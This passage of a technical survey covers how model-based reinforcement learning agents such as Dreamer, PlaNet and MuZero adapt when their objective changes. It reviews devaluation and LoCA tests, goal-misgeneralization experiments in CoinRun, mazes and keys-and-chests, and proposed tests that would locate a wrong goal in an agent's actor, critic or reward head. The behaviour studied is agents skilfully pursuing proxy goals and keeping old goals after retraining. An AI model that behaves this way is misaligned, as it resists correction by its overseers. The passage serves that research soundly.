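where q is the number of blocks the recorded trajectory had taken to reach the goal, and λ sets how strongly the controller should stay there afterwards. The controller never receives q as an input. With the new cost, its plans for nearby goals arrived early and stayed. It then averaged 94.5% success at pushing a T-shaped block into position while replanning after every block.

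LePlanner is partly amortized, but any planner that scores only the final state gives no credit for arriving early. Bansal and colleagues' comparison search planner succeeded at the block-pushing task 34% of the time when it replanned after every block of actions and 90% when it carried out all five blocks. Repeatedly putting off reaching the goal when replanning would produce that pattern, though other causes could too.

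Someone watching a procrastinating agent might conclude that it wants to hover near the goal without touching it. An inspector can find the real explanation, but needs to know how far ahead the agent plans and how often it replans, as well as its cost function.

A planner's cost function can also be misleading in itself. Many planners score a predicted state by its distance from the goal in latent space, where two places on opposite sides of a wall can be close together. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) changed only the cost function and kept the world model and search method fixed. The agent had to reach a point that might be in another room, through a doorway. With latent distance as the cost, the search planner succeeded 84% of the time on the 25-step version of the task. With a critic that had learned how long it takes to get from one state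 to another, it succeeded every time. On the 100-step version, the critic raised the success rate from 13% to 73%, but with a second world model it made no improvement at that length.

Sommer and Schilling proved that a world model's accuracy doesn't determine whether latent distance is a good cost. Stretching the latent space along some direction, and adjusting the encoder and dynamics to match, leaves the model's predictions just as accurate but can change which of two goals is nearer. Someone who reads "minimize distance to the goal" in a planner's code still has to find out which states are close together in the model's latent space.

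### What a gap in return can show

When an actor earns less than a planner, the two must behave differently somewhere. Lin and colleagues proved a minimum for that difference:

largest difference in action probabilities ≥ (1 − γ)² × difference in return / (2 × largest reward)

The left side is the largest difference, across all states, between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, so the highest possible return is 100. If the planner earns 20 points more than the actor, the formula guarantees only that in some state their probabilities differ by at least 0.001. Even a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, guarantees a difference of only 0.005. Real differences are usually much larger, but the return alone doesn't show which states they occur in or what the actor is doing there. Small errors repeated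 over hundreds of steps can make a robot fall over even if it wasn't aiming to fall.

A good return is not much more informative. HumanoidBench rewards agents at each step for staying upright, and Boyalakuntla and colleagues point out that a policy can collect plenty of this reward without completing the task. In their maze task, the agent earned an average of 353 points but never succeeded. An actor that had learned only to stand still safely could score about the same as one that was trying and failing to find the exit.

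In the corridor with ten rooms, when the coin is placed at random, the actor that always enters the last room does no better than one that picks a room at random. Both have a gap of 0.90, so measuring how much reward they earn can't distinguish an actor that reliably goes to the wrong place from one that has no consistent destination.

To separate a different goal from poor competence, researchers would have to score the actor on other goals as well. They could propose a goal G and calculate

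competence at G = (actor's score on G − random actor's score) / (planner's score on G − random actor's score)

where the planner is now pursuing G. The result is 0 for an actor no better than chance and 1 for one as good as the planner. With coins placed at random, both actors have a competence of 0 at finding the coin. At reaching the last room, the first actor scores 1 and the second scores 0.

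This measurement works only when the candidate goals conflict. In the original training levels, where the coin was nearly always in the last room, an actor would score well on both goals or on neither. Researchers should also choose the candidate goals before they look at the failures, because almost any behaviour would score well on some goal invented afterwards. The planner would need a critic retrained for each goal, or a task short enough not to need one.

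Before proposing rival goals for a trained Dreamer, researchers should check whether its actor really makes worse choices than the planner. They could score both sets of choices by the agent's own world model and objective, and by what happens in the real environment. If the planner scores higher only by the agent's own predictions, the error is in the model, reward head or critic, and the actor's choices may be sound. If the planner scores higher on both, the actor is failing to achieve something that the objective correctly rewards. Researchers would then need to examine the outcomes of the actor's failures. Widely varying outcomes suggest imprecision, while skilful progress towards the same wrong outcome from many starting points would be evidence of a different goal.

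## Experiments that change the reward after training

Researchers can also investigate what drives an agent's behaviour by changing the value of an outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Psychologists have done this for decades with rats trained to press a lever for food, and call it outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then tests the rat on the lever again. Pressing earns no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from new meals that the food has lost its appeal. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less, because it depended on what the rat expected to get, and a habit if the rat presses as much as before. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the usual translation into reinforcement learning, where goal-directed behaviour corresponds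 to a model-based system and habit to a model-free one.

Adams found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reproduces this result in simulation. But overtraining doesn't always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking some beforehand.

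A good test also has to rule out the possibility that animals press less simply because they are full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes before each test to drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing or another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after the earned flavour than after the other, although they had drunk about the same amount of each.

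### Devaluation in a Dreamer agent

If engineers edit a trained Dreamer's reward head so that a target worth 4 points is now worth 1, and freeze everything else, the agent behaves exactly as before. By the psychologists' criterion, this behavior is a habit, no matter how little training the agent has had.

PlaNet could change its behavior at its next decision, but only if the relevant rewards lay within its planning horizon. Many other planners estimate rewards beyond that horizon with a critic trained on the old rewards. If the devalued target lies beyond the horizon, such a planner may keep heading for it until someone retrains the critic.

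The result can't show whether a Dreamer actor has a goal of its own, because the edit changes a component that the finished actor doesn't use. The actor would carry on in the same way whether its weights held only habits, a represented destination or an internal search with its own standard for comparing plans. The same result would reveal more about a rat, because poisoning the food changes how much the rat itself values it.

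Passing the test would not prove that an agent plans, either. An agent can store a successor representation (a prediction of how often it will visit each state) and multiply those predicted frequencies by the current rewards. It would respond to a new reward at once without simulating anything. *Predictive representations* notes that this could explain the results of the earlier devaluation studies as well as planning does.

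The outcome is harder to predict when the Dreamer agent resumes training, because its actor could adapt to the edited reward head through further practice in imagination.

### The LoCA test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) uses the logic of devaluation to test artificial agents that keep learning. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of two terminal states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but can never leave it. The test has three phases.

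1. T1 is worth 4 points and T2 is worth 2. The agent starts from anywhere and trains until it has learned the task.
2. T1 drops to 1 point and T2 stays at 2. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new reward there and nothing else.
3. The rewards stay at 1 and 2, and the agent again starts from anywhere.

Only one reward changes, but the best action changes almost everywhere outside the zone. In a state 10 steps from T1 and 15 from T2, with a discount of 0.97, going to T1 is worth about 2.95 points (4 × 0.97¹⁰) in the first phase and going to T2 about 1.27. After the change, going to T1 is worth only 0.74, so the agent should go to T2 instead. But it hasn't visited this state since the change, so it has to combine the new reward it saw at T1 with what it learned earlier about the routes to both targets.

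A simple model-free agent can't do this, because in the second phase it updates its estimates only for states near T1. An ideal model-based agent would head for T2 from the first episode of the third phase. To measure how far an agent falls short, van Seijen and colleagues paused training at intervals during that phase, started the agent roughly halfway between the targets, and recorded the fraction f of attempts that reached T2 in time. They then calculated

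LoCA regret = sum over evaluations of (1 − f) × training steps between evaluations

A regret of 1,000 is equivalent to failing every evaluation for 1,000 training steps and then succeeding every time. In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues tested a method that learned a table of transitions and rewards and recomputed all its values. It had a regret of 0, even when they made it learn slowly. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, had a regret of 14,920.

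They also tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top, and T2 was at the bottom with the car almost at rest. MuZero's regret was 2,240 with the best settings and 6,120 with the worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulated moves made little difference. PlaNet got no score because it couldn't solve the original task, which took 80 to 120 steps and was probably too long for its planner.

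MuZero adapted imperfectly even though it searches before every move. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) suggested that this is partly because MuZero's critic learns from value estimates that the agent stored when it recorded each experience. During the second phase the agent records nothing outside the zone, so the stored estimates for distant states still reflect a reward of 4 at T1. A planner that relies on such a critic still partly pursues the old objective.

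### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues simplified the test. They called an agent adaptive if its average return came close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases. They also identified four reasons why a model-based agent might not adapt.

1. It updates its value estimates only for the state it is currently in, which in the second phase is always near T1.
2. Its world model assumes the old policy. A model that takes one action and predicts two steps ahead has to assume something about the action in between, and away from T1 it assumes the one the agent used to take.
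3. It keeps a large store of past experience, in which old records of T1 paying 4 points interfere with the new ones.
4. It keeps a small store, which soon contains only experience from near T1, and its neural networks forget the rest of the environment.

Three simple model-based methods in a grid world showed the effect of the first two. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted. It used a one-step model and updated states chosen at random from the whole grid. In the second phase, the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting its 1 point. Only Sarsa behaved like an agent with an outdated goal, so a failure to adapt is not always evidence of one.

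Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two joints. The agent sees images of the arm and earns reward for holding the arm's tip on either of two targets. Both agents learned the task in the first phase but failed to adapt in the second. Clearing the stored experience at each change of phase didn't help.

Like DreamerV2, PlaNet failed, but it has no actor, so an actor stuck on its old goal can't explain both failures. PlaNet failed even with a much larger search than usual, which used 25 rounds of 4,000 candidate sequences of 50 actions each, or 5 million predicted steps for every action.

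Wan and colleagues found the cause by mapping the reward each agent predicted at every position of the arm. When DreamerV2 kept its old experience, its reward head overestimated the reward at T1. When they cleared that experience, the reward head predicted T1 correctly but was badly wrong elsewhere, including at T2. PlaNet's maps looked similar.

In a later run of the same task, DreamerV2 with a large replay buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 after the change. The true reward for T2 was 2. If the reward head still predicted about 2 for T2, T1 remained the better target by the agent's own objective, and someone who read the reward head's predictions would have correctly expected the agent to keep going to T1.

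These results don't show whether the actor would follow or resist a changed objective, because the agent's reward head hadn't changed correctly. Testing that requires an agent with a correct reward head.

### Repairing the reward head

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changed which experiences the agent deletes. An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest record when it is full. In this method, once there are enough records in the neighbourhood of a new one, the oldest of them is dropped. New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1, and the records from around T2 survive. A separate network, trained on random movement to recognise states one action apart, is used to identify neighbours. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from whole sequences, so for them the method can keep an old sequence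 and blank out its outdated rewards.

DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1, and both agents came close to the best possible return in the second phase. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version where the targets moved between episodes.

This is good evidence that a corrected objective can reach Dreamer's actor. The arm never left the zone around T1 during the second phase, so DreamerV2 must have learned in imagination to reach T2 from elsewhere. Its training procedure suggests how this happened:

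1. The reward head learns from the new records that T1 is worth only 1 point.
2. The agent starts imagined trajectories from recorded states all over the environment, including places it hasn't visited since the change.
3. Trajectories that reach T1 now earn less, so the critic lowers its estimates for the states they started from.
4. Trajectories from further away end in states whose estimates have already fallen, so the lower estimates spread outwards.
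5. Moving towards T2 now scores better than moving towards T1, and training adjusts the actor accordingly.

A target was about 25 actions away on average, so from many states a single imagined trajectory of about 15 steps could not reach either target. For those states, the change in reward had to pass through the critic. In longer tasks it would have to pass through the critic many times, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that DreamerV2's training might need further changes for such tasks. They tested only environments that were easy to explore.

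In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave the agent several reward heads, each for a different part of the environment. The agent groups states by the reward they bring, and in these tests it always found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When a classifier flags an unfamiliar reward, the agent discards the old records for the affected group. It then retrains that group's reward head with the rest of the world model frozen, while continuing to learn from imagined experience in every region.

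Dreamer and PlaNet both adapted much faster this way than with local forgetting. The new method changed how the agent updates its model but left how its actor learns largely unchanged, so much of the earlier delay was probably in correcting the reward head. The method required little extra memory or computing time, but it relies on rewards that divide the environment into neat groups, and many tasks don't have such rewards.

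### Training a new actor for a new objective

Engineers may want to replace the whole objective instead of correcting one reward. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues did this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) with Plan2Explore, an agent built on the first Dreamer. The agent first explores without a task. Five small networks each predict a compressed form of the next image, and the agent's temporary reward is how much their predictions differ. This draws it towards situations that its world model hasn't yet learned.

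Sekar and colleagues then gave the agent a reward function and used it to label the experience already recorded. The agent trained a new reward head on those labels, then trained a new actor and critic in imagination, without taking another step in the environment. Across 20 control tasks, the new actors performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward from the start, and they did better on a hopping task.

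The recorded experience has to cover what the new objective requires. Sekar and colleagues also trained actors to make the simulated cheetah run backwards and flip in either direction, using data from a Dreamer that had learned only to make it run forwards. These actors did about as badly as ones trained on data from random movement. Even a perfect reward function for running backwards could not have produced that behaviour, because the world model had been trained on too little backward running.

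*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) states that a Dreamer agent can in theory learn new behaviour without interacting with its environment, provided that its reward head is reasonably accurate and its experience covers the relevant states and actions well. Current robotics research runs into the same limit. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), the reward in imagination comes from a frozen classifier for each task, which judges whether an imagined state counts as success, so changing the classifier changes the objective. But one of the method's world models, A2World, was too inaccurate to optimize a policy in, so with that model the robot learns new tasks in the environment itself.

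*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) reverses the usual experiment by keeping the reward fixed while the robot's circumstances change. After training, it freezes DreamerV3's encoder and reward head and updates only the dynamics model. The actor then adapts using the old objective, without any new reward signal.

Dreamer 4 should make it easier to replace an objective, because *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* trains the world model on video before adding any rewards. But the penalty for moving away from the cloned human policy would stay the same, so the actor might only partly optimize a new reward that conflicted with what the human players did.

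### When retraining fails

An actor may perform poorly even with a correct reward head and a good world model. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all of the agent's past experience. By the end of all three runs, the actor had largely lost its earlier ability to cross a room divided by a wall. Its average return on that task was between 0.25 and 0.51, while a competent agent gets over 0.9.

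The reward head distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as it had when the agent first learned the task, and it never predicted a reward in the actor's failed attempts. Inspecting it would have correctly shown that the agent's objective still rewarded crossing the room, but not that the agent did not cross it reliably.

Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined attempts at the lost task. With DreamerV3's standard method, none of the three actors recovered the skill within 20,000 updates. One reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, another dropped to zero and lost a second skill, and the last never got above 0.57. Nijjer also tried a form of self-imitation, in which the reward head and the critic score the actor's imagined trajectories and the actor learns to copy the highest-scoring quarter. With this method, all three actors recovered the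 skill, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates.

Both methods used the same world model and the same starting states, so the information the actor needed was available in each case. Nijjer suspects that the standard method failed because the critic's estimates were too optimistic, but hasn't tested this. Three runs on small grid worlds don't show that standard retraining usually fails, and DreamerV2's success with local forgetting shows that it can work. Still, the result means that engineers who correct a reward head and retrain the actor have to check what the actor does.

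In a separate test, Nijjer froze an actor that had mastered one task while the world model kept training on another. The actor's return on its old task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 in the three runs. Its weights hadn't changed, but the encoder now represented the same scenes differently. A devaluation test on Dreamer therefore has to freeze the encoder too. Otherwise a frozen actor might stop going to the devalued target because the encoder gives it different inputs for the same scene, and an experimenter could mistake this for sensitivity to the new reward.

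### The direct test

The simplest experiment would be to edit only the reward head of a trained Dreamer, freeze the rest of the world model, and count how many imagined updates the actor needs to follow the new objective. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though there are similar ones.

| Experiment | Change to the objective | Actor | World model during retraining | Progress measured in |
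|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | Whole reward function replaced | New | Frozen except for a new reward head | Steps of earlier exploration |
| Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues | One reward, learned from new experience | Existing | Still learning | Steps in the environment |
| Alver and colleagues | One reward, learned from new experience | Existing | Frozen except for one reward head | Steps in the environment |
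| Nijjer | None | Existing, with a lost skill | Frozen | Updates to the actor |

Alver and colleagues came closest, but their reward head learned the new value gradually while the agent was already adapting. Their learning curves therefore combine the time needed to correct the reward head with the time the actor took to adjust.

In the direct test, engineers would edit the reward head in one step and then train only the critic and the actor. At intervals, they would compare the actor's choices with those of a planner that uses the same edited reward head. They would also train a second actor from scratch on the new reward. If the old actor needs many more updates than the second one, its earlier training is slowing it down.

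The engineers could also exclude one region from the states where imagination starts, and make sure that imagined trajectories don't enter it. Once the actor reliably goes to T2 from everywhere else, they would place it in that region. If it heads competently for T1 from there, retraining has changed its behaviour only where it practised, and the old goal has survived in the excluded region even though the reward head no longer contains it.

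## Experiments on policies that learn the wrong goal

An agent that keeps its old goal in places where it hasn't practised would skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have produced this failure repeatedly since 2021, but in agents without a world model or a reward head.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of policies learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues altered several games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to earn any. During training, which covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, the coin was always at the right end, next to a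 wall. When the coin was then moved to random places within reach, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, and it generally ignored the coin.

A character that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than a policy that ignores the coin, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Any attraction the agent had to the coin was therefore weak.

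Langosco and colleagues got similar results in a maze where, during training, a mouse had always found cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a red line and a yellow gem. Training had not shown the agent whether colour or shape mattered, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

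In the last game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

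The key-collecting agent would be harder to understand through a reward head than the coin-ignoring one. If a reward head in CoinRun confused the coin with the wall, an inspector could discover that by testing it. But the key-collecting agent had picked up many keys without ever earning a point for one, so a reward head trained on those episodes would probably predict, correctly, that a key earns no reward. An inspector could then wrongly conclude that the agent had no interest in spare keys.

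Shah and colleagues built a small grid world with the same structure. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shields earn no points. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen the grid without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

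### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new environment. "Capable" means that with a little further training it would do the task well, much sooner than if it learned from scratch. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally, so it covers an actor that has only habits.

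One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a failure of skill. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot smoothly around every obstacle and kept losing points. It scored worse than if it had done nothing, which would have earned about 0.

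Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the distinction. Their test compares how likely an observed path would be if the agent were heading for a goal with how likely it would be if the agent followed a simple rule for reacting to nearby cells. They checked the test on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had made the paths leading to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and it requires a list of possible goals in advance.

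### An actor and a critic that disagreed

Langosco and colleagues examined what the actor and the critic in the CoinRun agents had each learned. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall passable. An actor that followed its critic's value estimates should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both lead to the same behavior in a normal level, where the agent can't pass the wall.

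The critic is the closest thing to a readable objective in such an agent, but using it to predict the actor's behavior would have given the wrong answer every time. The actor and critic shared most of their layers, including all those that process the image. Sharing a transformer therefore doesn't guarantee that Dreamer 4's policy and value heads will generalize alike. However, the evidence comes from one game and one type of network, and Dreamer's critic learns partly from a reward head, which these agents lacked.

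A critic that ignores the coin may still be accurate, because it predicts the reward its own actor will get. A low estimate beside a coin is correct if the actor is about to run past it. The critic's clear error in CoinRun is its high estimate at a bare wall, where no reward arrives.

### How many exceptions training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often in the test. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until that region was quite large.

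Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a few exceptions might not be enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be perfect at the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and still do badly at the true goal. They measure a policy's failure in a level by its regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return in the level

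This has the same form as the amortization gap, but it uses real returns instead of the agent's own predictions.

Standard training aims for the policy with the highest average return, but in practice it stops at one within some ε of the best, where returns run from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the share α of training levels that are distinguishing is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy goal in every level. In the corridor with ten rooms, always entering the last room is such a policy when α and ε are both 0.01. The theorem guarantees only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

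The alternative is to judge each policy by its worst levels. Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the levels:

choose π to minimize the maximum, over all mixtures of levels, of the regret of π

A second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum comes within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of levels, however different from the training levels. This holds because, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level and has no regret, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything it needs to know about the level.

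Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, they stopped pursuing it at about 1%.

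The experiments also tested two methods that approximate the adversary. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner world, both methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regrets, which a program computed by solving each maze. It worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

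The remedy depends on having distinguishing levels to find. When the training set had none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The remedy also needs a correct reward in those unusual levels and a decent estimate of the best possible return, which is hard to get without solving the level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. In the key world, this estimate was so inaccurate that ACCEL did worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so agents rarely earned a high return by chance. The estimates therefore stayed low, and the levels appeared to leave little room for improvement.

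### What predicts which goal an agent learns

These experiments compare one intended goal with one suspected proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to test whether an agent's training history predicts which of many objects it will pursue. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then trained on a second target, and some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing one pair in a maze at a time and recording which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

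The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never required consistent preferences between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses were the most influential shape. The yellow gem result was the opposite, so neither feature matters more in general. Brown and Young also found that features from the first target kept some of their value after the second stage. When both targets shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the agent learned less about what was new in the second target.

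Their model of this process, latent policy gradients, treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the features of the current target until its total reaches a fixed level. In the simplest version, where the agent learns all features equally fast, each of the target's two features gains

(fixed level − target's current value) / 2

Suppose the fixed level is 4 and every color and shape starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 2 points each. The agent then trains on a red ring, which is already worth 2 because it is red. Red and ring gain 1 point each, so red ends at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. In a maze with a black cross and a black ring, the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in about 73% of the runs where it reaches either one, even though its latest training rewarded rings and gave nothing for crosses.

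The full model allows for the agent learning some features faster than others and confusing features with one another. It has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted those with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single type of network, in mazes where the objects were easy to describe by colour and shape.

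If Dreamer's actor behaves similarly, engineers who replace its reward head and continue training shouldn't assume that good performance on the new task means the old goal is gone. Training a new actor from scratch would avoid the problem.

### No test on a world-model agent

Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young all trained their agents with PPO, a model-free method. DreamerV3's actor learns in much the same way, but from imagined trajectories. That difference alone seems unlikely to stop the actor from learning the wrong goal, but no published test with a displaced goal has been found for Dreamer, MuZero or any other world-model agent.

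The closest experiment appears in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), which trained world-model agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on harder ones, but didn't move the coin. Comparing the world models' reconstructed images with the real ones showed that the baseline models failed to capture enemies that were new in the harder levels. A Dreamer agent could likewise fail to represent a coin in an unexpected place, and its reward head, critic and actor would then all miss the coin for the same reason. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) evaluated how well MuZero generalizes, not what goal it pursues when it fails to.

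Planners have a related problem, which is that they can aim for states they can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that imagine intermediate states and then try to reach them. In one grid world, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either item. About 3% of the targets generated for one agent were impossible states, and about 5% were real states that it could no longer reach. For example, an agent that already carried both items might aim for a state in which it had neither.

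The agent still aimed to defeat the monster but was following an impossible route, which an observer might mistake for having the wrong goal. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how many steps the agent would need to reach a target, so that the agent could reject unreachable targets. The agents made fewer impossible plans and did better in unfamiliar levels. That network wouldn't help in CoinRun, because the end of the level is reachable.

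Zhao and colleagues also added the network to DreamerV2, where it discards imagined states that couldn't really occur, so that they don't affect training. After 100,000 steps on Atari games, the benefit was negligible. The researchers suspected that DreamerV2's latent states were still changing too much for the network to keep up.

### A CoinRun test that could assign blame

A test on Dreamer could reveal more than the original one did, because Dreamer has more parts to question. Researchers would train DreamerV3 with the coin always at the right end and then freeze the whole agent. Each test level would have a fork, with a ledge leading up to the coin and a lower path leading to the bare end wall. Both routes should need only moves that the agent has practised, so that a failure can't be blamed on clumsiness. The researchers would then make these measurements:

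1. Check that the coin appears in the decoder's reconstruction and stays there when the dynamics model imagines the next steps.
2. Steer the character to the coin by hand and record the reward head's prediction on contact. Do the same at the bare wall.
3. Record the critic's estimates near the coin and at the wall, and compare them with what the actor goes on to earn from there.
4. Run a planner that looks 15 steps ahead with the same world model, reward head and critic. Start it once with the coin 10 steps away and once with the coin 30 steps away.
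5. Let the actor choose from the same starting points, and repeat with the coin removed.

The planner needs to be tested at both distances because the coin is within its horizon only in the nearer case. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a coin 10 steps away is worth 9.7 points. Even if the critic wrongly predicts 10 points at a wall 100 steps away, those are worth only 7.4, so the planner should take the coin. With the coin 30 steps away, the planner has to rely on the critic, and an error in the critic's prediction can lead it to the wall.

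| Faulty part | Reward head | Critic at the bare wall | Planner, coin 10 steps away | Planner, coin 30 steps away | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Low at the coin, high at the wall | High | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall | Same as the planner |
| Critic | High at the coin, low at the wall | High | Takes the coin | Goes to the wall | Same as the planner |
| Actor | High at the coin, low at the wall | Low | Takes the coin | No clear preference | Goes to the wall from both distances |

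In the last row, the critic can be accurate and still useless to the planner. It correctly predicts that this actor will never collect the coin, so neither path looks better when the coin is beyond the horizon. Researchers who tested the planner only at that distance might wrongly conclude that the critic is inaccurate.

Real results would probably be mixed. A reward head trained only on levels with the coin beside the wall might predict 5 points for either one alone, and several parts of the agent could be wrong at once. Freezing the reward head and retraining only the actor and critic on imagined trajectories from the test levels would help to tell these faults apart. This can repair a faulty actor or critic, but if the reward head is at fault, it will make the agent better at going to the wall.

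*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for the problem of a wrong reward head. Shah and colleagues give a small example. An assistant learns a customer's taste in flights from her past choices, as three weights for cost, stops and night travel. The customer dislikes all three, but every flight she chose was non-stop and every alternative had a stop. The weights −1, −5 and −3 explain those choices, and so do 1, −5 and 2. An assistant with the second set books expensive night flights. It compares every available flight by an explicit objective, and anyone who read the weights would see that the one for cost should not be positive. A reward head with thousands of weights can't be checked this easily, but researchers can still test it by moving the coin from its usual place.

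*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, predicting the results of its actions better can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent becomes more competent at reaching the wrong goal. Improving the dynamics model of a Dreamer agent that fails this test could therefore make the problem worse.

### Whether imagined practice would help

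A world model can generate far more practice than the real game, but not necessarily more variety. *MuDreamer* (2024) notes that Dreamer's imagined trajectories start from recorded states. So if every recorded level has its coin at the right end, nearly every imagined level will too, however many the model generates. The dynamics model and the reward head both learn from these same records, which never show a coin anywhere else.

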